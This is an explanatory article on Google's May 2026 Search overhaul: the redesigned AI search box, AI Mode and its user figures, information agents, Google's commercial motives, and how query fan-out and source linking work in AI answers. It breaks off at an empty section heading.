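# Google's May 2026 overhaul of Search: the AI search box, agents and their effects

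## What did Google change in Search on May 19, 2026?

On May 19, 2026, at I/O, its yearly conference for software developers, Google announced a redesigned search box, a newer AI model for Search's conversational answers, and agents and tools that would search, book and build things for users. Some of these features were available that day. Google scheduled the rest only for "this summer" or "the coming months".

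### Search before the overhaul

For most of its history, Search ran on keywords. A user typed something like "flights lisbon october", and Google ranked the matching pages in its index, a stored catalog of the web, and listed them on a results page. The unpaid links on that page are called organic results, and they are what journalists mean by "ten blue links". Advertisers pay for the other links, which Google labels and keeps in separate slots.

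Google began answering some questions on the results page long before it had language models to write the answers. The early instant answers covered sums, the weather and definitions. In 2012 Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them, and used it to fill panels of facts beside the links. By 2014 featured snippets were common. For these, Google copied a publisher's passage word for word from a single high-ranking page and put it above the other results.

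An AI Overview is a summary that one of Google's Gemini AI models writes from several web pages. Google shows it above the ordinary results, with links to some of its sources. Google first tested the idea in May 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, which was open only to people who signed up, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. The American launch followed a year later. In *Generative AI in Search*, Elizabeth Reid (2024), the vice president who runs Search, announced on May 14 that AI Overviews would reach hundreds of millions of people that week, and she expected more than a billion users by the end of the year. By late October 2024 the feature was available in more than 100 countries. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, an overview appears only when the company's systems judge that generated text would be especially helpful,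 for instance when someone wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources.

AI Mode is the part of Search where a Gemini model answers in conversation, with links, instead of returning a ranked list, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google introduced it on March 5, 2025, in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, as an experiment for what it called power users, people who wanted AI responses to more of their searches. Google first invited subscribers to its paid Google One AI Premium plan, through Labs, its program for volunteers to test unfinished features. The model splits one question into many related searches and combines the results, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In this trial version, users got ordinary web results when Google had too little confidence in the quality of an answer.

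On May 20, 2025, Google opened AI Mode to users across the United States without a Labs sign-up and gave it its own tab (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search*). India and the United Kingdom followed that summer. The worldwide expansion was nearly complete on October 7, when Google added more than 40 countries and territories, bringing the total above 200 (Budaraju, 2025, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*).

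AI Overviews and AI Mode are easy to confuse because both put AI-written text where links used to be. An AI Overview appears on a normal results page when Google decides to show it. AI Mode is a separate destination that the user enters through a tab, a button or a follow-up question. PPC Land notes that Google says the two may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different answers and links. The Gemini app, a standalone assistant that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, is separate from both.

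### The announcement, item by item

Reid described the changes in *A new era for AI Search*, a Google post published on the day of the conference. She also wrote that AI Mode had grown to more than a billion monthly users.

The headline change was the "intelligent Search box", Google's name for its new search field. It resembles the old box at first glance. Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026), an NPR report, described the old box as an austere, single-line field used for around 25 years. The new one expands as the user types, to fit a question of several sentences, and accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. It also suggests how to phrase the question, whereas the older autocomplete mostly guessed the rest of a short query. Shortcuts below the box lead to AI Mode, a spoken conversation and an image tool, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent'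 Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026).

Google called this the biggest upgrade to the search box in over 25 years. The claim is plausible given how little the box had changed, but it applies only to the box, not to Search as a whole. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site that tracks changes to search engines, had seen Google test versions of the design over the previous year, so the change did not surprise regular observers.

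Google also made Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model it released that day, the default in AI Mode for everyone. Google's "Flash" models are faster and cheaper than its "Pro" models. Another change let desktop users type a follow-up question directly beneath an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the first question. Google's *Just ask anything* had announced this feature for phones worldwide in January 2026. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment by an American nonprofit concerned with children and technology, describes the entry point as an "Ask Anything" box at the bottom of every AI Overview.

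Information agents are the first of what Reid called Search agents. The user describes once what to look out for, and the agent keeps checking in the background. It monitors blogs, news sites, social posts and Google's own live data on finance, shopping and sports, and sends a written update when something relevant changes. In Reid's main example, someone looking for a flat lists all their requirements at once, and the agent notifies them of suitable listings as they appear. Users can run several agents at the same time.

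Google also expanded what Search can help users book. Reid's example was a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, at a place that serves food late. Search gathers prices and availability, then links to a booking provider, where the user completes the purchase. For some services, such as home repair, beauty and pet care, users can ask Google to call businesses. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes the main shopping feature, a Universal Cart that holds products from different shops, tracks price drops and warns when two items are incompatible.

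Two of the promised features involve software that Search writes on request, using Gemini 3.5 Flash and Antigravity, Google's platform for building programs with AI agents. A generative interface is a layout, chart, simulation or tool that the model codes for one question, such as how a mechanical watch works. A mini app is a tracker or dashboard that the user can return to, for example for a wedding, a house move or a fitness routine. It can draw on live maps, reviews and the weather.

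The last item in Reid's post was Personal Intelligence, an opt-in setting that lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos when it writes an answer. Google had launched it for paying subscribers in January. In May it dropped the subscription requirement and extended the setting to nearly 200 countries and territories.

The table shows who was due to get each item and when. It is based on Reid's post, except for the Universal Cart entry, which comes from Google's list of 100 announcements. AI Pro and AI Ultra are Google's paid AI subscriptions. Ultra is the more expensive one, and Google introduced a new $100 Ultra plan at the same conference.

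| What Google announced | Who was to get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default model in AI Mode | Everyone, worldwide | That day |
| Follow-up questions from an AI Overview into AI Mode | Everyone, worldwide, on desktop and mobile | That day |
| Intelligent Search box | Everyone, in all countries and languages with AI Mode | Rollout began that day |
| Personal Intelligence without a subscription | Users who opt in, in nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages | That day for Gmail and Photos; "soon" for Google Calendar |
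| Information agents | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers first | "This summer" |
| Booking for more kinds of services, and calls to businesses | Everyone in the US | "This summer" |
| Generative interfaces | Everyone, free of charge | "This summer" |
| Universal Cart | No group or country named | "This summer" in Search and the Gemini app; YouTube and Gmail later |
| Mini apps | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US first | "In the coming months" |

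### What was live and what was a promise

The changes that took effect on May 19 concern how people put questions to Search, which model answers them, and what private data the model may use. None of them makes Search do anything while the user is away. The agents, the wider booking service, the shopping cart and the software written on request had not yet launched, so anyone who opened Google that evening would have found little new beyond a larger box and a smoother way into AI Mode.

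Reid had already announced several of these features at I/O a year earlier, including help with buying event tickets and reserving restaurants, answers that took account of a user's Gmail, and custom charts for questions about sports and finance. According to PPC Land (2026), Google's first automated calls to American businesses came in July 2025, and booking for restaurants, events and appointments was released across the United States in November 2025. The booking feature announced in May 2026 therefore extended a working service. The 2025 announcement included nothing like information agents or mini apps, the two features that Google initially limited to paying users.

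Some news accounts differed from Google's announcement on these conditions. PPC Land described information agents as limited to the United States at first, but Reid's post set no such limit, and the release matched her post. On June 12, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* that Ultra subscribers had the agents in every language and market where AI Mode was available. Search Engine Journal's *Google I/O Didn't End SEO. The Risk Is Somewhere Else* (2026) grouped generative interfaces with the features for subscribers, mainly in the United States, although Google had promised the interfaces to everyone for free.

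### The links remain

A more serious misreading, shared by many readers, was that Google was about to replace its list of organic links with a chatbot. TechCrunch announced that "Google Search as you know it is over" and said the era of the ten blue links had ended. TIME (2026) reported that the new Search could disrupt whole industries, and quoted a writer for The Verge who feared that much of the web Google depends on would collapse. Notebookcheck's *Google responds to concerns that Search is over* (2026) traces part of the alarm to a phrase in the TechCrunch article, "Instead of returning a simple list of links", which spread quickly on social media.

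Google had not announced an end to ordinary search results. Reid's post told users that they would go on getting "a range of results from Search, just like you do today". On May 20, after the alarm had spread, Google's press account wrote on X that "AI Mode is not the default experience in Search", and that using the new box would not mean seeing only AI features. A spokesperson told an editor at HuffPost that Google was still showing blue links alongside AI responses, and that "people have to choose to navigate to AI Mode". SearchResearch's *The only constant is change* (2026), written by a search specialist, advised worried readers to relax, since making AI more prominent is not the same as removing the organic results.

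A search from the new box still leads to a results page, which may have an AI Overview above the organic links. The redesign also kept the Web tab, which lists traditional results.

The confusion is understandable. After watching Google's demonstration video, the reviewer for TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026) thought that AI Mode was now part of the classic box. He asked Google whether people who don't want AI could opt out. Google's emailed reply repeated the assurance about a range of results but offered no way to refuse the new box. It added that the suggestions help users write long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful". So the box removes no links, but it encourages the kind of question that Google prefers to answer with AI.

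Google also did not commit to keeping the links where they were. The phrase "a range of results" does not specify how many organic links a page will have or how far down they will start. In late August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reported that Google was testing overviews that open at full length for some queries, with no click on "Show more". The organic results were still on those pages, but much lower down.

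## Why did Google rebuild a search business that was still growing?

Google's search business was doing well when the company rebuilt it. On the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), three weeks before the overhaul, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that Search revenue had grown 19% in a year and that the number of searches had reached a record.

Google says it overhauled Search because users have questions too long for keywords and search more when Search can handle them. TechSpot's *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image* (2026) suggests in its headline that Google was responding to ChatGPT. Google's earnings calls also point to a commercial motive, since the company shows ads on only about a fifth of searches and hopes AI will let it sell ads on more. These reasons are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

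### Longer questions

In Google's post of May 19, Reid wrote that curiosity "doesn't always fit into keywords" and that people were searching more as they discovered what Search could do. The best evidence of longer questions came in February, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional searches. He added that nearly one in six used voice or images, that a "significant portion" led to a follow-up question, and that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch.

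These numbers compare searches in AI Mode with searches in regular Search, rather than tracking the same people over time. People with long questions have more reason to open AI Mode than people who want a football score, so its queries would be longer even if nobody's curiosity had changed. Google has shown that many people will type long questions when given the space, which is a fair reason to build a bigger search box but a weaker reason to give it to everyone.

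### How many people use the AI features

AI Mode had more than 100 million monthly users in the United States and India in July 2025, according to *Alphabet google earnings q2 2025 ceo sundar pichai ai*, techyes' copy of a report by The Verge. In October, Pichai said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had over 75 million daily users worldwide. By the day of the overhaul, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, and Google said its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026) reported that AI Overviews had reached 2.5 billion users by then. The latest figures here come from Pichai's published remarks of July 22, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

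| Date | Service | Users | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Mode, US and India only | Over 100 million | A month |
| October 2025 | AI Mode | Over 75 million | A day |
| October 2025 | AI Overviews | Over 2 billion | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Gemini app | Over 650 million | A month |
| February 2026 | Gemini app | Over 750 million | A month |
| May 2026 | AI Mode | Over 1 billion | A month |
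| May 2026 | AI Overviews | 2.5 billion | Not stated |
| July 2026 | AI Mode | Over 1 billion | A month |
| July 2026 | Gemini app | 950 million | A month |

AI Mode's 75 million users in October 2025 were a daily count and its billion users in May 2026 were a monthly one, so the two figures don't show that use grew thirteenfold. A monthly count includes anyone who used the service even once in the month. A daily count of 75 million could therefore mean anything from 75 million monthly users, if the same people came back every day, to 2.25 billion, if nobody returned within 30 days. A billion monthly users could mean as few as 33 million on an average day, so the figures don't rule out a fall in daily use.

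The evidence that it did not fall is Google's statement about queries. Four doublings in a year mean that AI Mode's queries must have grown at least sixteenfold. Google did not give the starting number, and some of the growth must have come from the worldwide expansion.

A "user" also means something different for each feature. Anyone whose search triggers an AI Overview counts as a user, even if they didn't want one. Typing a follow-up question under an overview opens AI Mode, so AI Mode's billion users probably include many people who never decided to try it. Only the July 2026 figures postdate the overhaul, and they don't show how many users the new box added, because Pichai again said only that AI Mode had passed a billion.

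### The threat from chatbots

The new Search looks much more like ChatGPT than the old one did, but the resemblance is weak evidence of why Google changed it. Google's record number of searches also seems to count against the idea that it was losing people to chatbots.

Google could have set this record while losing market share, if its rivals took most of the market's growth. On the October 2025 call, Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, suggested that Google's AI products and ChatGPT were all enlarging the market for "search-like behavior". As a hypothetical example, if Google once answered every question people put to a machine, and the number of questions then doubled while Google's own number rose by a tenth, Google would report an all-time high even though its share had fallen to 55%.

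It is hard for outsiders to tell how many searches Google has lost to chatbots. Chatbot user counts don't measure the loss, because people also use chatbots to write letters and code. Google's executives did not offer a measure of their own either. In February 2026 a Barclays analyst asked whether the Gemini app's 750 million monthly users were the right measure for comparing it with ChatGPT. Pichai talked about rising engagement and retention and added that many people were also getting an AI experience inside Search, but he did not make a comparison with ChatGPT.

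Google's sales and marketing costs rose 12% year on year in the last quarter of 2025 and 23% in the first quarter of 2026. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, attributed both increases mainly to marketing for the Gemini app and Search. This may suggest that Google was worried about keeping its users, since a company with a secure hold on them has less need to advertise a search engine that nearly everybody already knows. However, some of the money was clearly for launching the Gemini app.

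The Gemini app gives Google another reason to put conversation into Search. If people come to prefer asking an assistant, Google would rather they used its own, but the app still carried no advertising in April 2026. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the company was concentrating on free use and subscriptions in the app and focusing its advertising work on AI Mode. When people take a question from Search to the Gemini app, Google therefore loses the chance to sell ads beside the answer. It keeps that chance if they use AI Mode, which is part of Search. Pichai said in February that he had seen no evidence of the app taking activity away from Search, but adding conversation to Search could help protect Google's ad revenue if that changes.

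Competition probably explains the urgency better than Google's own account. People's long questions would have justified keeping AI Mode as a tab for those who liked it, but they do not explain why Google worked so hard to remove the need to choose between AI Mode and regular search.

### From three products to one

In October 2025, seven months before the overhaul, Pichai indicated that Google's search products would become simpler over time. Gawrelski had asked him whether AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search would still exist side by side in a year or two, and whether the user or the algorithm would choose between them. Pichai replied that Google once had separate searches for text, images and video and later combined them as "universal search", and he said to expect "evolutions like that". He did not say whether the user or the algorithm would choose.

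Universal search is only a partial precedent. It mixed several kinds of result on one page, but nearly all of them were still links. Merging AI Mode with Search changes the kind of result people get, as well as where they find it.

At a briefing on the overhaul, Reid said Google wanted to eliminate the "friction" between AI Overviews and AI Mode. techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), another copy of a report by The Verge, quotes her as saying that most users "don't have to think about where to go" and can use the box they know. That familiarity is Google's great advantage over newer rivals such as OpenAI, because Google can change what the box leads to without having to persuade people to form a new habit.

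By July, Pichai was telling investors that people were adopting "one seamless search experience". In November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, also described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product. The Gemini app stayed separate. Pichai had told Gawrelski that having two "surfaces", Search and Gemini, let Google serve a wider range of needs.

### Do the AI features create new searches?

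Google's executives say that AI increases the total number of searches. Pichai said in October 2025 that AI Mode was "already driving incremental total query growth for Search", and in July 2026 he repeated the claim and said that AI Overviews had the same effect. Incremental queries are those that people would not have made without the feature. Even large growth in AI Mode would add no incremental queries if people used it only for questions they would otherwise have typed into ordinary Search.

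Pichai gave no number in either remark and did not explain how Google had distinguished new searches from old ones. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) was similarly brief, saying that AI Overviews were "driving overall Search growth". A convincing test would withhold an AI feature from a random group of users and compare how much they and other users searched. Google is well placed to run that experiment and may well have done so. Outsiders would need to see the result for all kinds of searches, since searches that trigger an AI Overview could increase while others decreased.

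Google's executives have mostly cited record query totals in public, which prove little about AI Mode's effect. Schindler said in April that the number of queries grows every year, so new records are expected. In July Pichai reported another all-time high during the football World Cup, which would have sent people to Google even without AI Mode. Google has also added more ways to search, such as Circle to Search, which lets people search for something on their phone's screen and was available on more than 580 million Android devices by February 2026.

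A faster growth rate is better evidence than a record high. Pichai said that queries grew faster in the third quarter of 2025, largely because of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that AI Overviews had a stronger effect among younger people. The timing is consistent with his explanation, since AI Mode was spreading around the world that summer. The faster growth would also be consistent with a change in what counts as a search.

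Conversation produces such a change almost automatically. Someone choosing running shoes in the old Search might type one query and read three of the pages it listed. In AI Mode, the same person might enter three queries to meet the same need: a request for a recommendation, a question about which pair costs less than $100, and a "yes" when the model offers to compare two of them.

Google counts follow-up questions as new searches in at least one place, the free Search Console tool that shows website owners the searches their pages appeared in. PPC Land's *google ai mode now counts toward search console totals* (2025) reported that Google had included AI Mode in the tool's totals by June 17, 2025. Google's documentation describes a person who asks a follow-up in AI Mode as "essentially performing a new query", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries,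 Not In Generative AI Reports*. One site owner found "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing" among the queries in her report.

That rule applies to website owners' reports, and Google may count differently for investors. Pichai did not define a query in his remarks. Conversation can also lower the count, because someone who used to rephrase a search four times before finding a good page may now need only one question. It is unknown which effect is larger, but since a "significant portion" of AI Mode queries lead to a follow-up, some of the reported growth probably came from the conversational format.

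Schindler said on an earnings call that AI Max, a tool for advertisers, had "unlocked billions of net new queries" in the third quarter of 2025. The queries were new only to the advertisers, whose ads Google could now match to more of the searches people were already making. On the same call, Schindler told an analyst to keep this separate from growth in the number of searches.

The claim that AI Overviews and AI Mode generate additional queries is plausible but unproven. They have probably led people to ask Google some questions they would once have asked a friend or not asked at all, but Google has not disclosed how many such questions there are or how many have commercial value.

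### The bet on an unproven format

Google's old results page was one of the most profitable products on the internet. Search brought in $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. Google knew much more about what a results page earned than about what an AI conversation would earn.

Schindler said in October 2025 that AI Overviews earned "at approximately the same rate" as ordinary results, counting the ads above, below and inside the summary. He gave no such assurance about AI Mode, where Google was still testing ads, and said it was too early to go into details. In February 2026 he said the company was "in the early stages of experimenting", and in April its newest ad formats for AI Mode were still pilots and tests. Three weeks later Google made it easier for everyone to move from AI Overviews into AI Mode, although it had still given no such assurance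 about AI Mode's earnings.

AdExchanger's *alphabets revenue skyrockets and ai overviews gobble more of the search pie* said that the two AI products were taking a meaningful share of searches but had "yet to generate significant revenue". In February the analyst Gawrelski asked how Google would earn more from long conversations, which users valued more for the answer than for the links. Schindler replied that AI was increasing the number of searches, including commercial ones, and that Google could place ads on long searches that had been hard to make money from, because Gemini was better at identifying what people wanted.

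His reply contains most of the commercial case for the overhaul. Only about 20% of searches carry ads. A question about the French Revolution probably earned Google nothing before, so Google loses little when it moves to AI Mode. Google gains if Gemini can find a commercial angle in some of the other 80%, and in April Schindler said he saw "upside in that coverage number". Subscriptions are a second source of income, and Pichai pointed out on the same call that paying users could already get more powerful models in Search. The risk is in the 20% of searches that do carry ads. When someone looking for insurance or a hotel moves from a page of paid links into a conversation, Google has to earn about as much from the conversation as it did from the page.

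Google was also short of computing power. Pichai said in April that Google's cloud business, which rents computers and AI models to other companies, would have had higher revenue if it had been able to meet demand. The cost of producing an AI answer in Search has been falling, but each free answer still takes up chip time that Google could have sold to cloud customers.

In the first full quarter after the overhaul, searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, but growth in Search revenue slowed to 12%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and the earlier earnings calls. *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) concluded that use of AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue.

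## How does the new search box turn a question into an answer?

A user can ask Google in everyday language for "a private karaoke room for six on Friday that serves food late". Google used almost the same request in May to advertise its booking service, but it also works as an ordinary search question. It is fairly hard to answer in full because Search has to combine information from several places. A bar's website may list its rooms and prices but not when the kitchen closes, and a review that praises the late-night food may leave out the size of the rooms.

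### What goes into the box

The new search box grows with the text, so users can reread a whole question and correct it before they search. In a single-line box, the beginning of a long question slides out of view as they type. Tom's Guide's *Google Search just got the biggest makeover in nearly 30 years* (2026), however, describes the biggest change as the prominence of inputs other than text, which users can combine in one search.

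A "plus" menu in the box lets users add a document or a picture from the gallery or camera, according to 9to5Google. Someone could photograph a poster for a karaoke bar and type "does this place serve food after 11?" Presumably the model first identifies the bar from the photo and then searches for it in words. A user with the bar's menu open in Chrome could also attach that tab and ask which dishes are vegan, without copying anything into the box.

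The "Talk" shortcut under the box starts Search Live, the spoken version of Search. The "Create" shortcut opens Nano Banana, Google's image generator, inside Google Lens, the company's tool for searching with pictures. Create makes a new picture and doesn't look anything up.

The suggestions that appear as you type have also changed. After "private karaoke r", the old autocomplete might offer "private karaoke room near me", largely because other people had searched for it. The new suggestions might include "private karaoke rooms for a small group with food on a Friday night", which perhaps nobody has typed before. (Both examples are invented.) Google calls the feature "AI-powered", so a language model probably writes or selects the suggestions. Tom's Guide reported that Google was also bringing such suggestions to AI Mode.

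A suggestion that adds conditions gives Search more detail, but it may also add a condition the user doesn't care about. For example, someone who accepts the "small group" version narrows the search, even if a big room would have suited them just as well.

### When an AI Overview appears

Unless the user takes the AI Mode shortcut, Google decides whether to show an AI Overview on the results page. Google says it shows one when generated text would be especially helpful, but that criterion reveals little about how it decides.

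Some of the known exceptions date from the first weeks of AI Overviews in the United States. In May 2024 Google (2024) acknowledged that people were sharing "odd and erroneous overviews" on social media, along with many faked screenshots. According to 9to5Google, Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical queries, showing fewer overviews for the kinds of queries where they had not proved helpful, and tightening the conditions for health questions. Google already aimed to show no overviews for hard news, where an answer has to be both fresh and accurate. These rules are two and a half years old, and Google may have changed some since.

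The karaoke question seems likely to get an overview. It isn't about news or medicine, and its several conditions make it the kind of long question that Google considers best suited to an AI response. A search for the name of a particular bar is less likely to get one, since the user probably just wants the bar's website. These are inferences from Google's general descriptions, and the only sure way to check them is to run the searches.

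### How query fan-out works

In November 2026 Google explained the next steps to website owners in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers how it chooses links and checks its AI answers. Schwartz (2026) quoted the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

For an AI Overview, Google starts with the ranked results for the user's own words, checks that they are relevant to the query, and gives the model snippets from those pages to base the overview on. Snippets are short extracts, so the model may never receive a useful fact deep inside a long page. Petrarca (2026), in *Google’s New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages*, advises publishers to write sections that make sense on their own. This advice is based on Petrarca's interpretation of the document, but it is sensible if the model works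 from extracts.

Next, the model "may also run one or more related searches" to find good pages on different parts of the question, a step called query fan-out. Because this step is optional, some overviews rest on the first set of results alone. Those results are probably enough for a short factual question, but the karaoke question has several parts that a single page is unlikely to cover.

The table shows how Search might split it. The sub-searches are an illustration and do not come from Google.

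| Possible sub-search | What it would settle | Where the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| private karaoke rooms near me | Which venues exist | Local listings and venue websites |
| karaoke room for 6 people | Whether the group fits | A venue's page about its rooms |
| karaoke bars open late friday | Whether the place is open | Opening hours and listings |
| karaoke bar kitchen closing time | Whether there is food late at night | Menus and customer reviews |
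| private karaoke room price per hour | The likely cost | Price lists and booking sites |

The last row covers the price, which the user never asked about, because fan-out can cover related aspects of a subject as well as the exact words of the question. That can save the user a second search, or it can add unnecessary detail to the answer.

Google runs these searches on its index, not on the live web. If a bar shortened its kitchen hours this morning, the index may still have the old ones. Google's ranking considers how fresh a page is, but it cannot reflect a change that Google has not yet crawled.

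Splitting the question also creates a problem that someone reading ordinary results would solve without thinking. The user wants one bar that meets every condition, but each sub-search finds bars that meet one or two. Suppose one page shows that a bar has a room for six, and another shows that its kitchen stays open until 1 a.m. The bar still doesn't qualify if the kitchen is open that late only on Saturdays, or if the second page describes another branch of the same chain. The model has to recombine the conditions when it writes the answer.

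Google has given little public detail about how the model generates its search queries. Petrarca points to R4T-Diffusion, a framework for query fan-out that Google described in published research, and to a Google patent on "information gain", which describes how an AI assistant may find further topics connected with a first query. Both suggest that Google wants the extra searches to find new information rather than return the same pages. But companies patent and publish many ideas that they never put into a product, so neither is proof of how Search works today.

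### Writing the answer and attaching the links

The model then writes its response from the results it has gathered. Engineers call this grounding. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as connecting a model's output to retrieved source material, so that the answer is based on documents the system can cite. Without it, the model would have to rely on what it learned in training, which is unreliable for details such as a particular bar's opening hours.

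According to Rijo, a grounded response includes a record of the passages it drew on, the searches that found them and the part of the answer each source supports. Rijo is describing the technique in general, as several companies sell it. If Search keeps a similar record, that would explain how Google can put a link beside a particular sentence.

Google calls the linking step corroboration. After the model has composed the response, it "cites and links to the pages that support the information in the response". Linking comes after writing, so the pages the user sees may differ from the pages that shaped the answer. If four pages gave the model the same fact, Google may link to only one of them. It might also link to a page that confirms a sentence but wasn't the model's main source for it. This second possibility is an inference from Google's wording, which requires only that a linked page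 support the answer.

Google also applies checks before it shows a response, and it continues to evaluate responses afterwards. These checks do not catch every mistake.

In the last step, Google can display a source as a small link icon inside the text, in a group of source cards, or in a carousel that the user expands to see site names, logos and article titles. Google chooses among the supporting pages by weighing relevance and quality signals from ordinary ranking against its aims of providing a clear layout on desktop and mobile and a "diverse set of helpful sources".

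Readers are probably more likely to notice an icon beside the sentence about late food than a page inside a closed carousel, which takes another tap to reach. Google changed its link placement on October 15, 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, reported that Google was moving links within the text further up in AI Mode and AI Overviews. It was also expanding the carousels that highlight Preferred Sources, the outlets a user has asked Google to favor. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, added that carousels for developing topics would reach more regions and languages, and that Google was testing clickable names of creators and publishers in video results. Google's own announcement, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026), promised clearer links and more context about sources.

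The carousels for developing topics would matter little for the karaoke question, because it isn't about news. The links placed higher in the answer could matter more. If the first sentence recommends a bar, a link beside it lets the user check the kitchen hours before reading the rest.

### Why the top result may get no link

According to Google, ranking first in the results gets a page considered for an AI answer but doesn't guarantee it a link. Website owners have long made ranking first their main goal.

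Fan-out is one reason, because a page can be the best match for the words the user typed but a poor match for the sub-searches. For example, a hypothetical bar called Echo Rooms might rank first for the karaoke question because its page is all about private rooms for parties, but the page has nothing on food. A local magazine's guide to late kitchens might rank thirtieth for the typed question but first for the sub-search about kitchens. The overview could then cite the magazine for the sentence about food and a listings site for the size of the rooms, and leave Echo Rooms out.

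Competition among pages for a link in the answer also increases. Suppose Google ran the typed question and all five sub-searches in the table and kept ten results from each. The model would have up to 60 pages to draw on, or somewhat fewer without duplicates. If all 60 were different, an answer with six links would leave out at least 54 of them.

The model may read a page that doesn't support anything in the finished answer. For example, a page about the history of karaoke doesn't help answer which bars serve food late, however highly it ranks. And because Google wants a diverse set of sources, it may link to only one of two pages with the same information.

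Some pages face extra restrictions. According to 9to5Google, Google told users in 2024 that it had limited the use of satire and humor, and of "user-generated content in responses that could offer misleading advice". A forum thread could therefore rank first in the ordinary results and still be a poor candidate for the overview. Owners can also restrict their own pages. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on December 2 that Google had added a section to its guide for website owners on controlling how their content appears in AI features.

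This helps resolve an apparent contradiction in published accounts of AI Overviews. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), which covers AI Overviews rather than the redesigned box, reports that the system bypasses traditional search rankings. But Google says its AI features are "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems". Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* made the same point while AI Mode was still a trial, describing overviews as built to show information "backed up by top web results".

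Both accounts can be partly right. If Google's description is accurate, the model works from pages supplied by ranking, so strictly speaking the overview does not bypass ranking. But the ranking may be for a search the user never typed, and the overview does not have to link to pages in ranked order. A site owner who compares the overview with the list of links below it could easily conclude that it bypasses ranking.

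In November Google began a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, and a couple of days later announced that a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, was coming to Search. Schwartz objected that if the AI features depend on ranking as closely as Google claims, the two changes should probably not have overlapped. The owner of a site whose links disappeared from overviews that month would have had trouble telling whether the new ranking or the new model was responsible.

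### From the overview into AI Mode

After reading the overview, the user may ask, "What about Saturday?" Typing this follow-up beneath the overview opens AI Mode, which keeps the first question as context. The model can then interpret the new question as a request for a private karaoke room for six on Saturday, with food served late.

When Google released this feature in May, it also let users switch to AI Mode by tapping "Show more" on the results page, 9to5Google reported. Google has continued to experiment with the buttons.

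Google promises that "your context stays with you" and that the links become more relevant as the conversation goes on. The links should improve because each new search can use details from earlier turns. A language model does not by itself retain one exchange when the next begins, so Google presumably gives it the earlier question and answer together with the new question. The model can then expand "What about Saturday?" into a complete question and fan it out again. By the third or fourth turn, the user may have mentioned the neighborhood, the budget and a vegetarian guest, and the model can search for all of that at once. In the old Search, the user would have had to retype every condition or combine the results in their head.

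When Search carries context into a follow-up question, it can also carry mistakes. If the overview wrongly assumed that the group wanted a bar in the city center, the answer to a follow-up about Saturday may rely on the same assumption. Users can correct the assumption only if they notice it, and they are less likely to notice it than if they had typed the place themselves.

The answer in AI Mode may also cite different pages from the overview that preceded it, possibly in part because of fan-out. Google describes only AI Overviews as starting from the ranked results for the user's own words. AI Mode may rely more on fan-out, especially for a short follow-up such as "What about Saturday?", which has few words to rank pages for.

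Search Engine Roundtable, whose readers mostly work in search marketing, wrote that the path from AI Overviews to AI Mode had "upset a lot of us". Part of the reason is surely that a site left out of an overview can still get clicks from the results below, whereas in AI Mode a site depends on being linked in the model's answer.

### How people use it

In late October 2026, five months after the overhaul, Pichai told investors that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones, Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The karaoke question, for example, has twelve words, whereas someone used to the old Search might have typed just four, "private karaoke room friday".

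Pichai had given the same ratio in February, before the new box existed. The unchanged ratio could mean that the box did little to lengthen people's questions, but it could also mean that questions grew longer in both ordinary Search and AI Mode. Short follow-ups also lower AI Mode's average, and Google spent the year making follow-ups easier. Pichai would have to give the actual lengths from before and after May to show what the box changed.

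One in five AI Mode searches now involves voice, images or documents, according to Kanchwala. Google's *Q4 earnings call* in February gave a figure of nearly one in six, but that covered only voice and images. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting documents, which the new box makes easier to attach. About four in five AI Mode searches still use none of these inputs, so the larger text field probably matters more for most of them than the "plus" menu.

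Pichai said on the same call that Google also handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month. That figure covers all of Google, including searches by people who point a phone camera at a plant and never open AI Mode.

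## Which Gemini model answers, and what does an answer cost Google?

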